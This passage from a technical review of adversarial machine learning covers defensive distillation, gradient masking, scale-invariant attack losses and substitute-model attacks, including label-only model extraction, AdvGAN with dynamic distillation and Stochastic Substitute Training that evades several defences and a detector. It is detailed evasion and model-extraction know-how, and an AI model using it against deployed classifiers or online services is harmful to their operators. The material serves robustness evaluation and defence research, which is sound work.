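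Katzir and Elovici concluded that defensive distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks and unsuitable against targeted ones. The evidence supports only a narrower conclusion about rounding. With two classes, the untargeted attack moves the image along

F₀ · (∇z₀ − ∇z₁)

where class 1 is correct, and the targeted attack moves it along

F₁ · (∇z₀ − ∇z₁)

Both factors are positive, so each entry has the same sign in both expressions, and the two attacks would produce the same image in exact arithmetic. They differ on a saturated network only because the computer rounds F₀ to zero. An attacker who wants any misclassification can also run a targeted attack on each wrong class and keep the best result.

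They also drew a much broader conclusion, that blocking targeted attacks would make the network unable to learn, since the attacks use the same gradients as training. This holds for defences that try to remove the gradients, but not for a defence that moves the decision boundary further from the images, which can leave the gradients intact and still force the attacker to make a larger change.

Carlini and Wagner could not explain one result. Dividing the logits by T had repaired the other attacks and should have repaired the fast gradient sign method too, but they wrote that distillation "still remains effective" against it. They cited the July 2016 report by Papernot and McDaniel, which describes the attack's failure at high temperatures but does not mention dividing the logits.

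The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks does not resolve this anomaly. Katzir and Elovici did not test the division, which should also keep the untargeted gradient from vanishing. Carlini and Wagner also define the fast gradient sign method in its targeted form, which the later experiments found to work even without the division. A single targeted step is a weak attack, which may partly explain the anomaly. It succeeded on only 42% of MNIST images and 51% of CIFAR-10 images against undistilled networks with random target classes, so some failures on distilled networks would be unsurprising. Carlini and Wagner gave no success rate for the attack after the division, so it is hard to tell how large the anomaly is.

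A similar repair did work on networks that were saturated for another reason. Aran Nayebi and Surya Ganguli had proposed a defence that penalises unsaturated units during training. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained small networks with this penalty. For a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy only from 97.2% to 96.6%. The gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images. Brendel and Bethge then computed the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids and used it to alter the images, which reduced the original network's accuracy to 1.7%.

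Brendel and Bethge's ReLU network is closer to a distilled network, because the saturation was in its softmax. They scaled down the last layer's output before computing the gradient, which has the same effect as dividing the logits, and accuracy under attack fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. The fast gradient sign method can therefore work again when an attacker rescales saturated logits, so the anomaly looks specific to the distilled networks or to how Carlini and Wagner ran the test. Brendel and Bethge cautioned that they could not be certain of the same result on Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks, because they lacked the source code.

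### Losses that ignore the scale of the logits

A network can have very large logits even if nobody intended them as a defence. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) points out that large weights can inflate the gaps between logits, for instance when training does not penalise such weights. The cross-entropy loss then often rounds to zero and attacks fail, but their failure does not show that the network is robust. The study recommends computing the gradient from logits divided by a constant, the fix Carlini and Wagner used.

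An attacker who divides the logits must choose the constant. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) treats this as a problem of numerical precision. Suppose that the attacker multiplies all the logits by c before the softmax, and let p be the resulting probability of the top class. Until an untargeted attack succeeds, the paper takes the size of the gradient as

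c · (1 − p) · |∇(z₂ − z₁)|

where z₁ and z₂ are the highest and second-highest logits. The rounding error does the least damage when this quantity is large compared with the error, for which the paper uses an upper limit of 2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻¹⁰ in 16-bit arithmetic.

The factor c · (1 − p) is small when c is very small, and also when c is large, because a large c saturates the softmax and brings 1 − p close to zero. With two classes and a logit gap of 400, the factor is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ without scaling. It rises to 0.00018 if the attacker divides the logits by 100, and peaks at about 0.0007 with a divisor of about 313. The best divisor depends on the gap for each image, so the training temperature is a good choice but not necessarily the best one.

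Another option is a loss that does not depend on the scale at all. Croce and Hein proposed one in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which they called the difference of logits ratio:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here y is the correct class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits. The attacker tries to increase this value, which lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and becomes positive only when another class has the highest logit. Multiplying every logit by the same constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant changes neither, so the value stays the same.

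Croce and Hein's loss is a ratio of differences between logits. For an image with logits of 10, 6 and 2, the ratio is −4/8 = −0.5. If distillation makes the logits 1,000, 600 and 200, the ratio is −400/800, which is still −0.5, while the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.018 to a number the computer stores as zero. If two networks differ only in the scale of their logits, the ratio and its gradient are the same for both at every image. Carlini and Wagner's logit objective does change with the scale, but their search over the constant c compensates for it. Croce and Hein's loss needs no such search. Their targeted version replaces the denominator with z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2, which prevents the loss from becoming constant when the target is one of the top classes.

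Small logits can also make attacks fail. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examined a form of adversarial training that gives some training examples more weight than others. Its networks appeared robust to projected gradient descent (PGD), a common attack that takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the original. Multiplying the logits by 10 before the softmax gave the attack stronger gradients, and the measured robustness fell noticeably. To attack a distilled network, one has to shrink the logits instead.

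Both problems also occur in models that classify text. Raina and colleagues, in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), found that text classifiers appeared much more robust when they were extremely overconfident or underconfident, giving the predicted class a probability near 1 or near 1/C, where C is the number of classes. They argue that some of the gains reported for adversarial training on text may come from this miscalibration. Changing the temperature can produce either extreme without changing any predictions, so an attack's success rate can vary greatly between models that make the same mistakes.

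Label smoothing can have a similar effect. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combined it with fast, single-step adversarial training and found that gradient masking accounted for a significant part of the high measured robustness.

Some researchers have continued to propose defences that rely on vanishing gradients. *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting* (2022) describes training a network until the logits of the wrong classes are so low that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss disappears, and claims that this protects against future white-box attacks that use this loss. Even if that is true when the loss is computed in the usual way, an attacker can rescale the logits or use a different loss, as Carlini and Wagner did against distillation.

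*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) again reports strong robustness for networks trained at raised temperatures. It attributes this to the gradient that PGD follows, which is small and points towards all the wrong classes at once, making the best direction hard to find. Both properties hinder an attack that uses the cross-entropy loss, but neither implies that the decision boundary is further from the inputs. An attack using the difference of logits ratio, or PGD with rescaled logits, would help show how much of the reported robustness comes from the scale of the logits.

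## Attacking a distilled network through a substitute model

An attacker who works on a distilled network directly has to compensate for its enlarged logits, for example by dividing them by the training temperature. The attacker can instead compute gradients on a substitute model with a similar decision boundary and apply the resulting adversarial examples to the distilled network. Gradient masking doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the distilled network's boundary roughly where it was, and a transferred example works whenever it falls on the wrong side of that boundary.

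Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) how to train such a substitute model using only the class labels that the target model returns. Papernot and McDaniel, who both worked on the paper, had proposed defensive distillation a year earlier.

### Training a substitute on labels

The attacker in this method doesn't know the target's architecture, parameters or training data. They can send the target an image x and observe the class it predicts,

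Õ(x) = argmax_j O_j(x)

where O_j(x) is the target's probability for class j. The probabilities themselves stay hidden.

In principle the attacker could copy the target by requesting a label for every possible image, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible MNIST images. Random noise did not work either. Substitutes trained on it failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the images that the target was trained to classify. The published method therefore starts with a few realistic images and derives the rest from them:

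1. Collect a small starting set S₀, for instance ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the images to the target and record the label it gives each one.
4. Train the substitute F on the labelled images.
5. Make a new image from every image in the set, using the substitute's Jacobian, and add the new images to the set.
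6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for several rounds.

If ρ is the number of the round, step 5 is

S_{ρ+1} = { x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ } ∪ S_ρ

J_F(x) is the Jacobian, and the square brackets select its row of derivatives for the class that the target assigned to x. Each pixel increases by λ if brightening it would raise the substitute's output for that class, and decreases by λ if brightening it would lower that output. Papernot and colleagues used a λ of 0.1. They wanted to query the target in directions where the substitute's output changes, because the substitute needs more labels there to approximate the target.

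With a positive λ, the step raises the output for the image's current class, so it tends to move the image away from the decision boundary. The researchers got better substitutes by switching the sign of λ every few rounds. After nine rounds, the substitute agreed with an MNIST target on 89.28% of test images, compared with 78.01% without switching. The researchers suggested that steps with a constant sign eventually push pixels outside the valid range. Negative steps may also help because they move images towards the boundary, where labels are most informative about its position.

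The set doubles in every round, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. An attacker who pays for queries, or fears detection, can let the set double for a few rounds and then extend only a random selection. Over ten rounds, this reduced queries from 102,400 to 3,600.

Once the substitute is ready, the attacker runs the fast gradient sign method or JSMA on it and sends the altered images to the target.

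This procedure differs from distillation as described so far because the substitute learns from hard labels rather than a teacher's probabilities. Amazon's service, one of the targets in the study, returned probabilities, but the researchers discarded them and kept only the most probable class. They considered an attacker who sees only labels more realistic, and also weaker, because a label carries less information. Training a substitute on probabilities is a separate technique.

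### Transfer from weak substitutes

A substitute can be a poor classifier and still produce adversarial examples that transfer. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST images to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on them without revealing its design. That network classified 94.97% of validation images correctly. The researchers then built one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they drew with a laptop trackpad. These substitutes were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate. They used the fast gradient sign method on each substitute, with an ε of 0.3, and MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% and 78.72% of the resulting images.

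The method also worked on models other than neural networks. With 800 queries to each model and substitutes based on logistic regression, a much simpler kind of classifier, the researchers fooled Amazon's model on 96.19% of altered images and Google's on 88.94%.

They concluded that the substitute's architecture has a limited effect on transfer. Their figures only partly support this. At an ε of 0.4, nine substitutes for one MNIST target had transfer rates between 43.48% and 75.74%. The best had the same architecture as the target, and the three worst had no convolutional layers. An attacker does not need to know the target's exact design, but a bad guess about its general type can lower the transfer rate substantially.

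To explain the transfer, Papernot and colleagues compared the gradients of substitutes and target. Under the fast gradient sign method, two networks whose gradients have the same signs at an image would yield the same altered image. For each pixel, they counted how often the sign was positive in the substitute (p), in the target (q), and in both at once (r). If the two networks' signs were independent, r would equal p · q. A chi-square statistic measures the departure from independence over N images:

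χ² = Σ (rN − pqN)² / (pqN)

The statistic was 596 for random signs and between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes. This rules out independence, but the size of the statistic does not predict how well examples transfer, since the substitute with the lowest value had the highest transfer rate.

### The experiment on distilled targets

None of the online services offered defensive distillation, so Papernot and colleagues trained their own distilled targets on MNIST at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. Each target had two convolutional and two fully connected hidden layers. The researchers attacked each one with the fast gradient sign method, both directly and through a substitute trained on the target's labels, and plotted the success rates over a range of ε.

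The direct attack failed, as the researchers expected from earlier experiments. The attack through a substitute succeeded at all three temperatures. In their explanation, distillation shrinks the gradients near the training images, while the substitute, an ordinary network, still has the gradients the attack needs.

The attack's success does not depend on temperature because the attacker uses only the target's predicted labels. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 leaves those labels unchanged. An attacker who queried the original and rescaled networks would therefore train the same substitute and produce the same altered images, each of which would fool both networks or neither. A defence that changes only the scale of the logits has no effect on this attack.

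Real distillation also changes the weights in other ways and may move the boundary slightly. Only a large shift would stop this attack, because an ε of 0.3 is far more than is needed to cross the boundary. Carlini and Wagner's closest adversarial examples for a distilled MNIST network were at an average L∞ distance of 0.14.

Comparing direct and transferred attacks is also a useful test for gradient masking. An attacker with full access to a network can do everything an attacker without access can, including training a substitute. If transferred examples succeed more often than direct ones, the direct attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel used this comparison to check a revised version of their defence.

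*Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) presents attacks on distilled networks with and without access to their parameters. Its white-box method, the ε-neighborhood attack, succeeded every time and produced its examples quickly. The paper extends this method to a region-based attack for the black-box setting, and adds a "bypass attack" that gets around the defence indirectly. It calls the success rate of its black-box attacks "considerable", which implies that they succeeded less often than the white-box attack. An attacker without access to the parameters would expect a lower success rate against any network, so the difference is not evidence that distillation helped.

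### Infinitesimal and finite changes

Papernot and colleagues drew a general lesson from these results about two kinds of robustness. A network is robust to infinitesimal changes if its gradients are small, because for a very small change δ

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + ∇F(x) · δ

A network is robust to finite changes of size ε to an image if its predicted class stays the same for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Low sensitivity to infinitesimal changes does not imply this robustness, because a local approximation of the network may be inaccurate for a δ large enough to change the predicted class. If the network is robust to changes of size ε, no adversarial example exists within ε of the image, so none within that distance can transfer from another model.

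They illustrated the difference with adversarial training. They trained two MNIST targets on a mixture of ordinary images and fast gradient sign examples, with an ε of 0.15 for one target and 0.3 for the other. Then they attacked both with the same method, directly and through substitutes:

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success of direct attack | Success through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
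| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The substitutes misclassified more than 93% of the altered images in every case, so weak examples do not explain the low rates in the third row. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against small changes is a form of gradient masking, which a substitute can evade, and that training against larger, finite changes blocks the attack. They also classed defensive distillation as gradient masking and recommended that future work on defences concentrate on finite changes.

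Their distinction is sound, but an ε of 0.15 is not close to infinitesimal, since it is about the average L∞ distance at which Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for ordinary MNIST networks. Both attacks on the first target also used a larger ε than its training did, so we should expect some success even without masking. The better evidence of masking is that transferred examples were much more successful than direct ones on this target. On the second target, the direct attack was clearly better at an ε of 0.4, as expected when a network's gradients are usable.

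The low success rates on the second target also apply only to the single-step attack that the researchers used in training. Wiyatno and colleagues report that this early kind of adversarial training soon turned out to rely on gradient masking as well, and that certain other attacks could get around it.

### Transfer with a confidence margin

Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation with adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network, rather than from a substitute trained on the target's labels. They argued that any effective defence has to stop transferred examples, since an attacker could otherwise create them on a model that is easy to attack and use them against the defended one.

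The closest adversarial examples transfer badly, because they lie just past the boundary of the network they were made for, and another network's boundary may be slightly further out. Carlini and Wagner therefore used the parameter κ, which they had set to 0 when measuring distances. The full form of their attack's objective function is

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

where t is the class that the attacker wants. With κ = 20, the function keeps falling until t's logit is 20 higher than any other, at which point the network gives every other class a probability below about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

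Carlini and Wagner first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose roughly linearly with the attack's confidence parameter κ, starting from κ = 0, and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. They then replaced the second network with one distilled at T = 100. Examples from the ordinary network still transferred, but the rate did not reach 100% until κ = 40.

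Two later studies repeated the test on networks distilled at T = 100 and found the same pattern. In *EAD*, transfer was poor for every attack at κ = 0. The Carlini and Wagner attack peaked at nearly 88% at κ = 40, and the study's own attack reached nearly 99% at κ = 50. An iterative gradient attack, which has no κ parameter, stayed below 2%. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) solved the optimisation problem differently, and its examples transferred nearly 98% of the time at κ = 50, averaged over target classes. It also notes that a very large κ makes adversarial examples hard to find even on an undefended network, which limits how far an attacker can raise it.

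The difference between κ = 20 and κ = 40 shows that the distilled network was harder to fool with these particular examples, but it does not necessarily measure the protection that distillation provides. The enlarged logits cannot explain the difference, because the attack measures κ in the logits of the ordinary network in both experiments. Whether an example transfers depends on the distilled network's predicted class, which does not depend on the scale of its logits. The decision boundary must have differed in position or shape.

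Distillation may have moved the boundary away from the images. This would fit the direct attacks, which needed 25% larger L2 changes on the distilled MNIST network than on the ordinary one. But doubling the margin need not double the distance from the image. Suppose an ordinary network's boundary is 1.76 from an image and the margin grows by 20 for each unit of distance past the boundary. An adversarial example with a margin of 20 is then 2.76 from the image, and one with a margin of 40 is 3.76 from it, only 36% further.

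Alternatively, the boundary may have a different shape but be no further away. Two ordinary networks trained in the same way may resemble each other more than either resembles a network trained at T = 100 on a teacher's probabilities. Examples made for one ordinary network would then transfer better to another ordinary network than to a distilled one, even if all three had adversarial examples at the same distance. Transferring examples between two distilled networks, with κ scaled up to match their larger logits, would help to separate these explanations. If this transfer needed no more than the equivalent of κ = 20, a difference in shape would be the more likely cause.

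Chance may also have contributed, because Carlini and Wagner describe only one pair of networks for each condition. The points at which the rates reach 100% also depend on the images that are hardest to attack, which may not be typical.

The cause matters less to an attacker than the larger change to the image that a higher κ requires. An attacker who relies on transfer must therefore alter images more visibly to fool a distilled network. Carlini and Wagner did not report the size of the changes at κ = 40. They recommended that designers of any new defence make high-confidence examples on an unprotected network and show that these fail on the protected one. A robust network must pass this test, but passing does not prove robustness, because a network can resist another model's examples and still have adversarial examples of its own close to the original images.

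### Distillation and gradient regularisation

Defensive distillation was supposed to make a network less sensitive to its inputs, but its loss contains no term for sensitivity. Gradient regularisation penalises sensitivity directly. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested its oldest form, double backpropagation. The paper that introduced defensive distillation had mentioned it as a possible defence, but Ross and Doshi-Velez knew of no earlier study of how well it worked as one. It trains the network to minimise

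H(y, ŷ) + λ · ‖∇ₓ H(y, ŷ)‖²

where H is the cross-entropy between the hard labels y and the network's probabilities ŷ, and λ now sets the strength of the penalty.

Ross and Doshi-Velez compared four networks on each of their three image datasets: one undefended, one distilled, one that used adversarial training and one that used gradient regularisation. They made fast gradient sign examples for each network and tested them on all four, which gave them white-box and transferred results from the same experiment.

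The distilled networks generally did no better than the undefended ones on adversarial examples made using other networks, and often did worse. On MNIST and notMNIST, they had seemed robust because their own gradients had rounded to zero, so attacks using those gradients left the input unchanged. They no longer seemed robust when the attack used a nonzero change computed from another network.

Gradient-regularised networks showed almost the opposite pattern. They were good at resisting examples made for the other three networks, and for large ε they generally did better than adversarially trained networks. But they seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, and the examples made for them also fooled all the other networks. An attacker could therefore use gradient regularisation to train a better substitute. On SVHN, examples from a gradient-regularised network fooled even a network trained with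 both gradient regularisation and adversarial training.

The comparison somewhat favoured gradient regularisation. Ross and Doshi-Velez chose λ by its accuracy on transferred fast gradient sign examples from a validation set, but ran distillation and adversarial training at only one setting each. Tuning those two defences could have narrowed the gap. It is less likely to have made distillation resist the attack, since Papernot and colleagues had already found that attacking through a substitute worked at T = 5, 10 and 100.

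For most images, the gradient of the distilled networks' loss on the correct label vanished, but for a minority it was so large that the average was the highest of the four networks. For wrong labels, the gradients of the log probabilities were many orders of magnitude larger than in the other networks. Saturation would produce both results. Gradient regularisation kept both kinds of gradient moderate. Ross and Doshi-Velez also combined the two methods by penalising gradients computed with a distilled network's probabilities, but this worked no better than double backpropagation alone.

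Gradient regularisation cost about as much as distillation. It slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training nearly tripled it.

Ross and Doshi-Velez asked 11 volunteers to label altered digits that had fooled a network. The SVHN images came from a targeted gradient sign attack with many small steps. The volunteers chose the attacker's class as the most plausible for 46.3% of the images made for the gradient-regularised network, 40.0% of those made for the undefended network and 1.7% of those made for the distilled network. On MNIST, where JSMA produced the images, the corresponding figures were 16.4%, 2.0% and 0%. Each volunteer saw only 30 images, so small differences mean little, but the attacks on the distilled networks almost never had to make a digit look like a different one to a person.

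## Building a substitute model by distillation

The label-only method uses only the class that the target model predicts. Many online services also return a probability for each class, and an attacker who receives these can distil the target. The attacker trains the substitute model as the student, with the target as the teacher network and its probabilities as soft labels.

The training loss can be the same as in defensive distillation, but almost everything else differs:

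| | Defensive distillation | Distilling a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the student | The model's developer | An attacker who can only send queries |
| Training images | The teacher's own training set | Whatever the attacker can collect, alter or generate |
| Architecture | The same as the teacher's | Any that suits the task |
| Temperature | High in training, 1 in use | Often 1 throughout |
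| Purpose | To replace the teacher with a network that is harder to attack | To obtain gradients for attacking the teacher, or a free copy of it |

A developer may distil a network to make it harder to attack, and an attacker may then distil that network again into a substitute model with usable gradients.

Researchers judge substitutes by different standards. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) separates three goals: matching the target's predictions on every possible input, matching them on the kind of input the target was built for, and performing the target's task accurately. Studies of adversarial examples measure transfer, meaning how often examples made to fool the substitute also fool the target. Papernot and colleagues found on MetaMind's network that a substitute can classify poorly and still produce examples that transfer.

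### What probabilities add to labels

A label shows only which side of a decision boundary an image lies on. Suppose the target's logits for an image are 10, 6 and 2, so it returns probabilities of 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003. The attacker alters the image slightly, and the gap between the top two logits narrows from 4 to 3.9. The label stays the same, but the second probability rises from 0.0180 to 0.0198. The attacker can tell from this rise that the change moved the image towards the boundary, without needing a gradient. With labels alone, they would have to keep altering the image until the class changed.

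Each output also gives information about every class. With ten classes, exact probabilities determine the differences between all ten logits, while a label identifies only the highest.

How much a substitute gains from the target's probabilities, compared with its labels alone, depends on how confident the target is. In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) trained some students on a teacher's probabilities and others only on its labels. Students trained on probabilities reached 47.34% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 81.44% on CIFAR-10, while those trained on labels reached 47.01% and 81.55%. Both differences are within the variation between training runs. The teachers were almost certain about most images, so their probabilities were close to hard labels. For the median CIFAR-10 image, the nine classes the teacher did not predict had a combined probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁷, far too little to influence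 a student trained at a temperature of 1.

### Softening probabilities without the logits

A higher temperature would bring out the information in those small probabilities. The attacker does not have the logits that the temperature divides, but does not need them. If S is the sum in the softmax's denominator at T = 1, then

p_i = exp(z_i) / S

log p_i = z_i − log S

(log p_i) / T = z_i / T − (log S) / T

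The last term is the same for every class, so it has no effect on the softmax output. Therefore

softmax(log p / T) = softmax(z / T)

The attacker takes the logarithm of each probability, divides it by T and applies the softmax. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The attacker then trains the substitute with its own softmax at the same T. Since all this happens on the attacker's computer, they can try many temperatures without sending another query.

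The logarithms give the logits up to the constant log S, which differs from image to image. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows that rounding can reveal even this constant when a language-model service lets users add biases to its logits. An attacker doesn't need the constant to make adversarial examples, because it affects neither the probabilities nor the predicted class.

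The constant does matter if the attacker trains the substitute to match logits directly. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, estimate it by assuming that the target's logits average zero for each image:

z_i ≈ log p_i − (1/N) Σ_j log p_j

For three common architectures, the true average was within about 0.00002 of zero, so the estimated logits were almost exact. Without the correction, they were off by 3.9 to 5.0 on average, about as much as the size of the logits themselves. (Papernot was one of the researchers on this study.)

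### What rounding and saturation remove

The identity holds for exact probabilities, but a service returns a limited number of digits. For the image with logits of 10, 6 and 2, softening to T = 20 gives:

| Probabilities the attacker starts from | Softened to T = 20 |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.402, 0.329, 0.269 |
| 0.982, 0.018, 0.0003 | 0.402, 0.329, 0.268 |
| 0.982, 0.018, 0.000 | 0.550, 0.450, 0 |
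| The same, with 10⁻⁹ added to each | 0.460, 0.377, 0.163 |

Rounding the third probability to 0.0003 does almost no harm, but rounding it to zero ruins the calculation, because zero has no finite logarithm. Programs often add a tiny number before taking the logarithm to avoid an error. The code in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, adds 10⁻⁹. The softened value of 0.163 then depends on the number added rather than on the image. Adding 10⁻¹² would have given 0.121.

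If the top probability is close to 1 and the service rounds to k decimal places, a class shows as zero once its logit is more than about 0.7 + 2.3k below the top one. This threshold is 5.3 for two decimals, 9.9 for four and 14.5 for six. The median gap between the top two logits in Ullah and Khojasteh's ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 14.4. With four decimals, a service using that network would therefore return a one and nine zeros for more than half of the images, even without a defence.

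Defensive distillation makes this much worse, because the enlarged logits push most losing probabilities to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and no temperature can recover them. (A service that computed its softmax in 64-bit arithmetic and returned every digit would preserve gaps of up to about 745.)

A distilled network's probabilities are useful only near the boundary. In the earlier example, where the boundary is at distance 2 from the original image, the losing probability is above zero in 32-bit arithmetic only within about 0.5 of the boundary. When printed to four decimals, it is above zero only within 0.05. Few ordinary images are that close. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, only 2.4% of images had a gap below 1. If distillation multiplied every gap by 100, only about that share would still have a non-zero runner-up probability in 32-bit arithmetic.

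For most queries, a network distilled at high temperature gives the attacker a hard label. The lost information is only a small obstacle to building a substitute. Ullah and Khojasteh's student networks did about as well when trained on labels as on nearly one-hot probabilities, and Papernot and colleagues' label-only attack had already worked on distilled targets. An attacker who wants more information can look for images close to the decision boundary by blending two images from different classes and repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes.

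### Static and dynamic distillation

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, used a distilled substitute to train a second network that produces adversarial examples. Their method, AdvGAN, adapts generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. AdvGAN's generator G takes an image x and outputs a change G(x). Training minimises

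L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv is low when the substitute assigns the altered image to the attacker's chosen class, L_GAN is low when the second network classifies the altered image as real, and L_hinge penalises changes whose L2 norm exceeds a set limit. The constants α and β set the relative weights of the three terms. After training, the generator produces 1,000 adversarial examples in less than a hundredth of a second.

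In static distillation, the attacker trains the substitute f once. They send the target b a set of images it was not trained on and minimise the cross-entropy H(f(x), b(x)) between the two networks' outputs. They then train the generator against the finished substitute.

This leaves a weakness. The substitute has learned to agree with the target on ordinary images, but the generator looks for altered images that the substitute misclassifies. Some of these exploit errors that the target does not share. Dynamic distillation corrects such errors by alternating between two steps:

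1. Hold the substitute fixed and train the generator against it.
2. Send the generator's altered images to the target, and train the substitute on the answers as well as on the original images, with the loss H(f(x), b(x)) + H(f(x + G(x)), b(x + G(x))).

The second step made a large difference to the success of targeted attacks. No pixel changed by more than 0.3 on MNIST or by more than 8 of 255 levels on CIFAR-10:

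| Target | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The MNIST substitute had the architecture of model C, which may explain why static distillation did best on that target. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls the choice of architecture fundamental to a substitute's success. With dynamic distillation, results on the three MNIST targets differed by less than four percentage points, so further queries seem to make up for a poor choice of architecture.

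Xiao and colleagues did not raise the temperature. They used plain cross-entropy on the networks' outputs, so a confident target would have given them little more than labels. They also did not state how many queries they sent. Dynamic distillation needs new answers from the target in every round, which could make it expensive against a service that charges per query. A fair comparison with static distillation would give both methods the same number of queries.

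*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) presents its attack as not depending on transfer. This seems too strong, because the generator's gradients still come from the substitute, and the examples still have to fool the target, which is a different network. Dynamic distillation makes transfer more likely by training the substitute on the images where its agreement with the target matters. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024), which builds on the method, criticises the original for limited transfer and for changing images too much.

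The study did not test a defensively distilled target. Its black-box attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded at most 12.2% of the time on MNIST and 24.3% on CIFAR-10, but in those tests the attacker had made the examples against an undefended model.

### Stochastic Substitute Training

*Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) describes an attack on defences that hide gradients. The attacker does not know the target's parameters or training data but can see its logits, which most services do not reveal.

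The attacker takes the images they want to alter, makes several copies of each, and adds a different level of random noise to each copy. They record the target's logits for all the copies and train the substitute to minimise the average squared difference between its logits and the target's. The noise rarely changes the predicted class but does change the logits, so the substitute learns how the target responds to inputs near each image.

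The loss uses no temperature, although it is close to the distillation loss at very high temperature. Hashemi and colleagues chose logits because floating-point rounding can erase the effect of slight noise on the probabilities. This problem would be worst on a defensively distilled network. They did not test one, but the method should work there, since the enlarged logits remain finite and the attacker can divide them by a constant before training.

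The attacker then runs the Carlini and Wagner attack on the substitute and sends each intermediate image to the target. The attack gives more weight to misclassification until the target is fooled, and then to keeping the change small. If a run fails, the attacker repeats the attack with a larger confidence margin κ.

On 100 MNIST images and an undefended target, this produced an average L2 change of 1.57. The average was 3.10 when the researchers trained the substitute without noise, and 1.25 when they attacked the target directly with full access. Training with noise therefore removed most of the disadvantage of attacking through a substitute.

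They also tested four defences:

- Random feature nullification sets half of the pixels to zero at random each time the network classifies an image. The attack succeeded on all 100 MNIST images, with an average L2 change of 2.13 if the network had to be wrong in more than 50 of 100 repeated classifications, and 2.96 if it had to be wrong in more than 90.
- Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel with a series of zeros and ones, which blocks the calculation of gradients. On CIFAR-10, single substitutes succeeded on 96% to 99% of images. Four used together succeeded on all of them, with smaller changes.
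- SafetyNet adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on 98% of MNIST images.
- Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generator can produce, and can reject images that have no close match. The attack succeeded on 80% of only 15 MNIST images, because each query was slow.

After attacking Defense-GAN through a distilled substitute, the researchers trained another substitute on noisy images with the ordinary correct labels, without querying the target. Attacks through this second substitute succeeded on all 100 images they tried, with smaller changes than attacks through the distilled one. The researchers suggested that Defense-GAN removes much of the noise before classifying an image, so the target's logits varied too little for the distilled substitute to learn much from them.

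The method required many queries. For random feature nullification, the training set had 70,000 noisy images, and checking intermediate results could add as many as 900 queries per attacked image. The four substitutes for thermometer encoding needed 320,000 noisy images in total.

Hashemi and colleagues compared their method with the label-only attack of Papernot and colleagues. With no pixel changing by more than 0.25, the label-only attack fooled random feature nullification on 47% of images under the easiest criterion, while their own method fooled it on 94%. The label-only attack never succeeded against SafetyNet. Hashemi and colleagues credit their method's advantage to the logits, but the two attacks also differed in other ways. The label-only attack started from 150 images, used fewer than 10,000 queries, and altered each image in a single step with no feedback from the target. Running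 their own iterative attack on a substitute trained on labels, with as many queries as their method used, would have isolated the effect of the logits.

### Attackers without suitable images

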